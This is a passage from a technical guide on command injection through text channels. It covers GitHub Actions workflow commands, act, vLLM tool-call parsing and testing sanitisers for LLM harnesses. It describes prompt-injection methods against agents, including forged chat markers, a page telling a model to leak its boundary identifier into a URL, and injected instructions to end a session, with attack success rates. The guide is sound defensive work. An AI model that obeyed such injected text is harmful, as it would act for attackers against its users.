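GitHub Actions runs a project's automated jobs through a program called the runner. A step in a job could give the runner commands by printing them to the log. *GitHub Widespread Injection* (Wilhelm, 2020) describes two forms of these commands. The newer form, `::set-env name=VERSION::alpha`, had to start a line, while the older form, `##[set-env name=VERSION;]alpha`, worked anywhere in a line. Both set the variable VERSION to "alpha" for all later steps.

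The runner searched every printed line for commands, no matter who wrote it. The VS Code project had a workflow that copied new issues to other projects and printed their titles, and anyone could open an issue. Wilhelm, a researcher at Google's Project Zero, wrote a title that set NODE_OPTIONS, a variable that the JavaScript runtime Node.js reads when it starts. The next step that used Node.js would run code he chose.

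Another workflow printed the details of a pull request (a proposed code change) as JSON. This put the attacker's text inside quotation marks, but the older form also matched in the middle of a line, so the quoting made no difference.

OSV's *Environment Variable Injection in GitHub Actions* (2020) rates the fault's severity as low, at 3.5. That score assumes an attack can't alter any data, which is hard to reconcile with Wilhelm's finding that the fault let an attacker run code in most cases. GitHub found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

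Wilhelm advised against fixing workflows one by one, because a programmer can rarely guarantee that no hostile text will reach the log. He suggested a separate channel for commands and warned that switching to one would break a lot of existing code.

### Files and a random off switch

GitHub published two remedies in October 2020. The first moved the commands that set variables and the search path into files. The runner creates a temporary file for each purpose and gives the step its location. To set a variable, the step writes a line such as `VERSION=alpha` to the file. Printing an issue title only adds to the log, so the title can't set a variable even if it contains the old command.

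The second remedy switches off command processing while a step prints untrusted text:

1. Generate a random token.
2. Print `::stop-commands::` followed by the token.
3. Print the untrusted text, unchanged.
4. Print the token between two pairs of colons, which switches commands back on.

The issue title predates the token, so it can't contain the line that switches commands back on. This protects mentions of commands too, because the log keeps every character. But a programmer has to remember the switch each time a step prints untrusted text, which is the difficulty Wilhelm had described, whereas the files protect even people who don't know about the problem.

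On 16 November 2020, GitHub disabled the two old commands. Many others stayed in the log, as GitHub's *About workflow commands* shows:

| Commands still in the log | What a forged one could do |
|---|---|
| debug, notice, warning, error | Add a false message |
| group, endgroup | Fold lines out of sight |
| add-mask | Replace a harmless word with asterisks, and stop a later step from passing it on as an output |
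| echo | Change whether the log shows commands |
| stop-commands | Make the runner ignore a later genuine command, such as one that masks a password |

Most of these commands do little harm, and a script can issue them with one line of output. The one in the last row is more worrying, so a step that handles secrets should still use the switch around untrusted text.

In October 2022, GitHub announced the same move for two more commands, set-output and save-state, which pass values between steps. It planned to disable the old versions on 31 May 2023. That July, GitHub postponed the removal because so many workflows still used them, and they continued to work but produced a warning.

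### The local runner that still obeyed

Developers often test workflows on their own computers with act, an open-source program that imitates GitHub's runner. GCVE's *GHSA-XMGR-9PQC-H5VW* (2026), a March advisory by Golan Myers, reports that act still processed the set-env and add-path commands more than five years after GitHub disabled them.

Myers tested version 0.2.84 of act with a workflow that printed the title of a pull request. The title came from a test file and contained line breaks that put each of three commands at the start of a new line. One set a made-up variable, another set NODE_OPTIONS, and the third put the attacker's folder first in the search path. All three took effect in the next step. GitHub's runner rejects these commands unless the workflow's owner has explicitly allowed them. Version 0.2.86 fixed the fault in act.

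According to the advisory, workflows that are safe on GitHub become exploitable in act. The test workflow is a poor example because it pastes the title straight into a shell script, so a title containing shell commands could exploit it on GitHub too. A workflow that prints commit messages with `git log` is a better example, since commit messages can contain line breaks and the shell doesn't run the printed text.

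Moving a command to a new channel makes the text inert only for programs that no longer parse the text for commands. After the move, a team should check its inventory for copies of the old parser, including those on developers' computers.

### Random boundaries

A separate file still needs a rule for telling commands from data. GitHub's files accept a multi-line value if a delimiter marks its end. GitHub's toolkit for programmers used the same delimiter every time. NVD's *CVE-2022-35954* (2022) explains that an attacker could include this delimiter in a value to end it early and set other variables. Version 1.9.1 of the toolkit's core package fixed the fault.

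A random delimiter prevents this. Suppose a harness joins several fetched pages into one text for a parser, and ends the first with `@@PAGE-END 5d0c41e89b7fa236@@`. The sixteen hexadecimal digits are random, so there are 2<sup>64</sup> possible identifiers. If the page contains a million different guesses, the chance that one is right is about 1 in 18 trillion. The parser treats a marker with any other identifier as ordinary text, so a manual can include an example marker without ending the page.

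This works only if the identifier is fresh, unseen and checked.

Each piece of text needs its own identifier from a secure random generator. Bash's RANDOM variable has only 32,768 possible values, so a page could list them all. Reusing an identifier is a subtler mistake. GitHub's 2020 shell example for stop-commands computed the token from the job's access key, so a second use in the same job would repeat a token that the log had already shown. The example in the current documentation generates a new token each time.

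Whoever wrote the content must not have seen the identifier. This is harder to ensure with an agent, because the identifier is in the model's prompt. An attacker could write a page that tells the model to add the identifier to the next web address it opens, and the attacker's server could then return a page containing that identifier. Using a new identifier for the second page makes the stolen one useless.

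The parser must also compare the whole identifier and reject anything else. If the harness already has the complete text, it can search for the identifier and choose another if it finds a match. This makes forgery impossible, even if the delimiter isn't random. GitLab could similarly choose a run of backticks longer than any in the text. If the text is still arriving, the harness can't search all of it beforehand, so the delimiter needs to be random.

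These conditions are easy to skip, as GitHub's current documentation shows. It warns that the delimiter must not appear on a line of its own within the value, and says to use a different method if the value could be anything. Yet its Bash example puts the fixed delimiter EOF around whatever a website returns, while the PowerShell example beside it generates a new delimiter.

A random identifier doesn't protect against text written by someone who knows it. If the harness gave the model a random string for closing the session, a user could ask for the string, and the model would close the session by answering correctly.

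The calculation also doesn't apply to a language model that reads the boundary, because a marker with the wrong identifier still looks like a marker. In tests by Yang and colleagues, misspelled chat markers fooled models about as often as correct ones in ordinary text. OpenClaw uses random identifiers in its boundary markers but still removes imitation markers from the text between them.

### What a structured tool call is made from

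GitHub's toolkit had functions for setting variables. According to OSV, they worked by printing a specially formatted string, though a programmer who called one had no reason to think about the log. Many tool calls from language models work in a similar way. The harness receives a function name and arguments in separate fields, but the server may have found them by searching the model's text.

In vLLM, the serving program whose Hermes parser appeared earlier, this depends on the `tool_choice` setting. The table draws on vLLM's *Tool Calling* and the program's source code.

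| `tool_choice` | What the model can write | How vLLM finds a call |
|---|---|---|
| auto | Anything | Searches the output for the format of that model's calls |
| auto, with a tool marked strict | Anything, but a call's arguments must fit the tool's schema | The same |
| required | Only a list of calls that fit the tools' schemas | Reads the whole output as a JSON list |
| A named function | Only arguments that fit the function's schema | Takes the whole output as the arguments |
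| none | Anything | Returns no calls |

A schema describes the fields a call must have and the values each field accepts. vLLM enforces the schema during generation by ruling out any next token that would violate it. In the "required" and named modes, the entire output is a call, so the server doesn't need to search for a marker. But some of vLLM's parsers don't support these modes and search the text for a marker instead.

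The strict setting may even make it more dangerous for a model to mention the opening tag in a sentence, because the rules for arguments could then force the model to continue with a valid call.

Setting `tool_choice` to "none" prevents a call from running but may still damage the text. With vLLM's newer parsers, the server still searches the reply for calls, discards any it finds and returns the rest. A manual written by the model could therefore lose its example call.

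### Recognising commands by identifier

A server can distinguish a marker from text that spells it by checking token identifiers before decoding them. vLLM's newer parsing engine does this in its first pass, which compares each identifier with a list of control tokens and forwards everything else as text. A second pass then searches that text for the spellings of markers.

In a code comment, the developers discuss a user who names the tool_call tag in prose, and the engine uses identifiers to work out which occurrence is the real command. But the second pass can recognise a marker by its characters, and the configuration file's description allows matching by identifier "rather than (or in addition to) text". A spelled-out marker may therefore start a call under one model's configuration but not under another's.

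Some parsers search the decoded text instead. vLLM's older parser for DeepSeek-V3 does so when it has the complete reply, and Modular's takes the reply as a string. The parser for the xLAM models accepts calls in several forms, including JSON in a code block, so a careful writer who puts an example call in a code block can turn it into a command. The Llama 3.2 models emit no special tokens around their calls, so a parser can't use token identifiers to tell a call from an example.

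Identifier matching also fails if the model uses the reserved identifier when it is only mentioning a marker, as models did in the copying test by Yang and colleagues. Encoding markers in the prompt as ordinary text helps here too, because the model can then copy ordinary tokens.

The identifier must also belong to a control token. In *How to custom end token in vllm serve cli?*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user made generation stop at identifier 198, which in the model's tokenizer is a line break that any reply might contain.

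### Closed lists and confirmation

A harness can check a structured command against a short list of permitted values before acting on it. vLLM's newer engine has an option, off by default, to reject calls to tools that the request didn't offer. This stops an example call to an invented tool from running, but not one that names a real tool.

A tool's arguments can also be limited to a closed list of values. In vLLM's documentation, a weather tool accepts only "celsius" or "fahrenheit" as its unit. A field that can hold only "continue" or "end" cannot hold a sentence, whatever the sentence mentions. The model can still choose the wrong value. When a request names the function, vLLM guarantees "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one".

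The harness can require a person's approval before it runs a command that would be hard to reverse. The approval request should show the actual function and arguments, because the model's description of them might be wrong or might repeat an attacker's words. The person should answer through a button or a separate prompt, because searching the chat for "yes" would make "yes" another command word.

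Confirmation suits rare commands. In the invented example with 10,000 messages, the model closes the session ten times, so a person would be asked to confirm about ten times. An agent that asked before reading each file would ask so often that people would probably stop reading the questions. An emergency stop should take effect without confirmation, because delay makes it fail.

### A separate field for ending the session

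The @@END@@ harness can use these parts to replace its stop parser. Every reply becomes a call to one function, `reply`, with two required fields. `session` accepts only "continue" or "end", and `text` accepts any string. The harness requests the function by name, so vLLM constrains the model's output to the schema. The harness shows `text`, then closes the session only if `session` is "end".

Suppose the user asks for a manual page that covers both the old command and the new one. The model produces:

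`{"session": "continue", "text": "Older versions stopped at @@END@@. Now set \"session\" to \"end\"."}`

| Stage | What happens to the page |
|---|---|
| Server | Takes the whole object as the arguments of `reply` |
| Harness | Decodes the JSON once, reads "continue" and leaves the session open |
| Terminal | Shows the sentence exactly, apart from any invisible bytes that start escape sequences |
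| History | Stores the two fields separately |
| Next prompt | Contains the text, which the tokenizer encodes without control tokens |

The inventory no longer needs a row for the stop parser, because no program searches the text for @@END@@, but it still needs rows for the reasoning parser, the terminal, the tokenizer and the model.

The `session` field also handles a case that no rule about the message could, where a user asks for the closing string and nothing else. The model can put @@END@@ in `text` and "continue" in `session`, while a real farewell has "end" in `session`. The proof that no sanitiser can be inert, reversible and transparent requires at least one text to be active. No text is active for this command any more, so a sanitiser that changes nothing has all three properties.

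The order of the fields matters because JSON is a text format with control characters. The model has to put a backslash before each quotation mark inside `text`. If it omits the one before "session", the string ends early. If `text` comes first, the schema then requires the `session` field, and a model that was explaining how to end a session might well write "end". The same omission cuts the sentence short but leaves the session open if `session` comes first. The harness should check that the server produces the fields in the schema's order.

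A harness with other tools can use the "required" mode and offer `reply` alongside them. A search tool could then run in one turn, and the manual page could appear in the next. vLLM would still parse each output as a list of calls.

### What the change costs

Old and new channels usually have to coexist, and the old one can still be triggered by accident until the last program stops using it. GitHub removed set-env about six weeks after announcing the fault, but was still accepting set-output from the log nine months after announcing its replacement. A harness with few users can switch in one release. A framework whose users rely on a stop word, as AutoGen's do, will need a setting that keeps the old behaviour, with the new field as the default.

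According to vLLM's documentation, the smaller Llama models often fail to write function calls in the correct format when no schema is enforced. Enforcing a schema corrects the format but introduces delay and faults of its own. The first request that names a function can take several seconds longer while the server prepares the schema's rules.

*tool_choice*, a user's bug report on Hugging Face, describes a failure with the GLM-5.2 model and vLLM 0.24.0. The model produced special tokens that the rules didn't allow for, and the server returned an error. With four tools and no limit on reply length, the request ran until the client stopped waiting. A harness should set length and time limits, and treat a failed reply as "continue".

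If a model can't produce structured output, the harness has to keep commands in the text. The best substitute is then a whole-message rule with clear instructions. The harness can also ask for confirmation when closing a session would lose unsaved work.

The separation also disappears whenever a program flattens the fields into a single string, as a chat relay that accepts only text or a memory feature that summarises old messages might do. jscaldwell55 (2025) reported that vLLM's streaming parser for Kimi K2 let tool-call markers leak into the reasoning field, and that the agent frameworks LangChain and AutoGPT failed when the markers appeared there. A program that receives flattened text should show or store it, but not search it for commands. If the program's behaviour depends on whether the session ended, the harness should send it the `session` field.

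Separate fields can't prevent a model from following instructions in the text it reads. If a fetched page contains an instruction to finish, the model could put "end" in `session`, and the harness would accept it as a valid command. Models trained to separate instructions from data follow such instructions less often. The harness can also ignore "end" in any turn where the model has just read outside content, and ask the user whether to end the session.

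## Testing whether a sanitiser works

A harness that can't give every command its own field still depends on a sanitiser. The sanitiser can fail because its rule is wrong or because the clean text never reaches the parser, so a team has to test both the sanitiser's rule and the path the text takes through the harness.

### Turning the requirements into tests

P is the parser, s is the sanitiser and d is the decoder. The table gives a test for each property and the expected results for two correct sanitisers, one that deletes @@END@@ repeatedly until none is left and one that uses the tilde escape.

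| Property | Test for every text t | Deletion | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | P finds no command in s(t) | Pass | Pass |
| Reversible | d(s(t)) equals t | Fail | Pass |
| Transparent | If P finds no command in t, s(t) equals t | Pass | Fail |
| Idempotent (a second pass changes nothing) | s(s(t)) equals s(t) | Pass | Fail |

The escape isn't idempotent because it escapes its own tildes. It turns `@@END@@` into `~1~1END~1~1`, and a second pass turns that into `~01~01END~01~01`. No sanitiser s that changes any text can be both reversible and idempotent. If s is idempotent and changes a text t, then t and s(t) are different texts with the same output, so the original can't be recovered from that output alone.

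The test suite should record these expected failures, because an unexpected pass can also mean something broke. Suppose a developer notices `~01` in a log and makes the encoder skip anything that already looks escaped. The encoder now passes the idempotence test, but `@` and `~1` both encode to `~1`, so the decoder can't reliably recover the original text.

In *Fast and Precise Sanitizer Analysis with BEK*, Hooimeijer, Livshits and colleagues checked 24 web sanitisers and found 19 idempotent but only 2 reversible. They also took seven versions of a function that escapes HTML and tested whether the order of applying two of them changed the result. It did for 15 of the 21 pairs, and in the other 6 the two versions behaved identically. If a harness uses two sanitisers, the tests should run them together, in the harness's own order.

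### Running the real parser

A test that reuses the sanitiser's search pattern will repeat its mistakes. The tests should call the stop parser's own code, send replies through the server in both streaming and non-streaming modes, and load the tokenizer with the production settings.

*Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (2024) tested 11 HTML sanitisers, written in five programming languages, on generated HTML fragments that are hard to parse. The sanitisers often parsed the fragments differently from a browser. Automated attacks got past all but two of the sanitisers, and all 11 also removed harmless input.

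The tests should also run with the sanitiser off, and every command in the test set should then activate its parser. If a command doesn't, its test may be passing with the sanitiser on only because the text never reaches the parser.

### Building the test set

Each command in the inventory needs its own version of these cases:

| Kind of text | Example for @@END@@ |
|---|---|
| Plain | Alone, in a sentence, on its own line |
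| Overlapping | `@@END@@END@@` |
| Nested | `@@E@@END@@ND@@`, and the same with more layers |
| Mixed with another command | `@@E@@STOP@@ND@@` |
| Case and white space | `@@end@@`, `@@ END @@` |
| Unicode | `＠＠END＠＠`, before and after each of the four normalisation forms |
| Encoded | `%40%40END%40%40`, `%2540%2540END%2540%2540` |
| Padded | Hundreds of invisible characters, then the command |
| Very long | Thousands of nested commands, with a time limit |
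| Streamed | The command cut into chunks in every possible way |

A seven-character command can be cut in six places, so streaming adds a manageable 64 possible divisions to test. The test should put ordinary text on both sides of the command and compare the output for each division with the output for the undivided text.

Some variants are commands only in certain parsers. The stop parser ignores `@@end@@`, so a transparent sanitiser should leave it unchanged. The test can determine the expected result by running the parser on the original text.

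If the sanitiser takes the command as a setting, a team can also set a short command and test every short text. With the command set to "aba", there are 1,092 texts of one to six letters made from a, b and c. Deleting "aba" once from one of these, "aababa", leaves "aba". This method finds faults in the logic that nobody thought to write a test for, but not faults that depend on particular characters, such as look-alikes.

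Tests should also use genuine documents, to check whether the sanitiser changes text it should leave alone. These should include the harness's manual, source code that contains the commands, pasted logs and documentation of chat formats, as well as family emoji and Persian text, which need invisible characters to display correctly. Each output should be compared with the exact text expected. OpenClaw's tests missed an offset error because they checked only for placeholders and complete markers.

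### A test with 16,415 variants

Yang and colleagues generated 16,415 variants of chat markers. They changed the case, inserted white space and zero-width characters, and used full-width letters and the four normalisation forms. They then measured how many variants put a reserved identifier into the prompt:

| Treatment | Variants that produced a reserved identifier |
|---|---|
| No defence | 27.3% |
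| `split_special_tokens` on | 5.1% |
| Filters that list the markers | 0% |
| Nameless tokenization | 0% |

With the setting on, the share reached 18.3% on Qwen3.8-27B, whose tool markers the setting doesn't split. These percentages don't measure an attacker's chance of success, because an attacker can choose a variant that works or write the original marker.

The filters' 0% result covers only the strings tested. For more variants generated at random in the same way, it would suggest a failure rate below about 0.02%, with 95% confidence. But attackers don't choose at random, and the variants Yang and colleagues describe don't include nested markers. A filter that deletes each marker in a single pass could score 0% on this test and still turn a nested marker into a real one.

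For nameless tokenization, the result follows from the design if the reserved identifiers lie outside the ordinary vocabulary. Testing is still useful because it can show that the harness has loaded the wrong tokenizer or that the two overlap.

Some sanitisers are also guaranteed to work, as long as no later step changes the text. These include the tilde escape and a loop that stops only when the real parser finds no control tokens.

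For more complicated sanitisers, Hooimeijer and colleagues' tool can check all possible inputs. An engineer translates the sanitiser into a small language, and the tool checks whether any input could produce a given attack string. All seven HTML functions blocked every attack string meant for the text between tags, but only one blocked every string meant for the inside of a tag. Translation took several hours per sanitiser. The language lacked features needed to model a browser's parser, so the proof covers only a list of known attacks, and a browser might accept others.

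### Checking the tokens in each prompt

A log of the text can't show whether a marker reached the model as a reserved identifier, so tokenizer tests have to compare token numbers. Zhan and colleagues checked every case in their experiments before the model generated anything. A team that encodes untrusted text as ordinary tokens can adapt their checks by encoding each test prompt with and without the defence:

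1. Both versions decode to exactly the text that the harness meant to send.
2. Without the defence, the untrusted part contains a reserved identifier.
3. With the defence, the untrusted part contains none.
4. The tokens outside the untrusted part are the same in both versions.

Comparing the decoded text with the original input catches an encoder that removes reserved identifiers by deleting the markers. Checking that reserved identifiers appear when the defence is off catches a misspelled test marker, which would never have produced one anyway.

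### Tests that include a language model

Token checks give the same result every time, but a model's replies can vary even with settings meant to prevent this. When Zhan and colleagues repeated identical runs, between 0.8% and 23.7% of individual outcomes changed. They ran each comparison three to five times and accepted a difference only if it was statistically significant in every run.

The limit on reply length can also distort the results. If a reply is cut off before the model calls the attacker's tool, the attack counts as a failure even if the defence did nothing. Zhan and colleagues raised the limit for Seed-OSS-36B because the original one had cut off 11.8% of replies.

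A fixed list of attacks can make a defence look much better than it is. Zhan and colleagues encoded forged markers as ordinary tokens, then tried six respellings chosen in advance. They also searched 115 to 133 spellings per model, picked the best on one set of cases and measured it on another. These are the attack success rates on the direct-harm cases:

| Model | No defence | Best of six respellings | Best spelling from the search |
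|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

On Llama, the defence reduced the attacker's success rate by 45 points when tested with the fixed list, but by only 6 points when tested with the search.

Small tests can miss damage to ordinary work too. On 57 tasks without an attack, agents completed 69.0% with the defence and 64.9% without it. The difference wasn't significant, but the test could reliably detect only differences of about 13.6 points or more, so it could easily have missed a ten-point loss. Comparing tokens is more sensitive, because if the defence leaves every token of a harmless document unchanged, the model receives the same input.

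### A sanitiser whose output went nowhere

*fix(security): sanitize WebFetch/WebSearch output via PostToolUse hook* (clawtom, March 2026) proposed a sanitiser for nanoclaw, an open-source agent program. The sanitiser removed Anthropic's refusal test string from web pages and search results. It was a hook, a function that the agent software runs after a tool finishes and that can replace the tool's output.

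The hook found the string and produced clean text, but returned it in a field called `tool_response` instead of the expected `updatedMCPToolOutput`. A reviewer, Dhebrank, found that the software silently ignored the unknown field and gave the model the original page.

clawtom had written that the sanitiser caught the string in a real attack, and that a Wikipedia user later confirmed it had "stopped working". The submitted code can't explain that. The agent may have been running another version, or the string may have stopped working for a different reason.

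The next day, clawtom corrected the field names and used the software's own type definitions so that the compiler could reject a wrong name. clawtom also made the search case-insensitive and offered to add tests for the cleaning function later. Those tests could have passed even before the correction, because the fault was in how the hook returned the text.

The corrected hook probably still had no effect on web pages. According to Anthropic, `updatedMCPToolOutput` replaces only the output of MCP tools, and the company's guide to hooks lists WebFetch, which reads web pages, as a built-in tool. A type check would have accepted the March correction because the field name was valid. According to Anthropic's release notes, a release between 27 April and 1 May added a hook field that works for every tool. Even with that field, the software ignores a replacement for a built-in tool's output if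 the replacement has the wrong structure.

An end-to-end test would have caught both faults. The team could put a harmless made-up string on a test page, set the hook to remove it and have the agent fetch the page. If the string appears in the next request to the model, the hook isn't working.

### An acceptance checklist

Before release, the team should confirm that:

1. Every parser in the inventory has tests that run its real code, including any separate streaming code.
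2. Each test command works with the sanitiser off and does nothing with it on.
3. The sanitiser passes and fails the property tests as expected.
4. Genuine documents come through unchanged, or with only the changes that the team has agreed to accept.
5. The model can still issue every real command.
6. For an open model, the token checks pass for user messages, tool results and stored history.
7. A test string sent along each route is missing or rewritten in what the final reader receives.
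8. The tests run again after any change to a parser, tokenizer, chat template or library.

Logs can then reveal errors that the tests missed:

| What to log | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Each command carried out, with its source and the text around it | Accidental activations |
| Sessions that a user reopens straight after they close | Accidental activations |
| Sessions left open after the model's last answer | Missed commands |
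| Each rewriting, with the rule, the source and the text before and after | Damaged mentions |
| The text and token numbers that the final reader received | A sanitiser whose output never arrives |

The harness has to record the last row at the point of delivery. In Anthropic's software, for example, the telemetry captures a tool's original output before the hook runs, so it can't show what the model received. The log should store commands in escaped form so that they don't trigger anything in a program that later reads the log.

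Someone should regularly read a sample drawn only from the commands carried out and the texts rewritten, because a sample of all messages would contain too few of either. In the invented example with 10,000 messages, a random sample of 100 would contain @@END@@ less than half the time.
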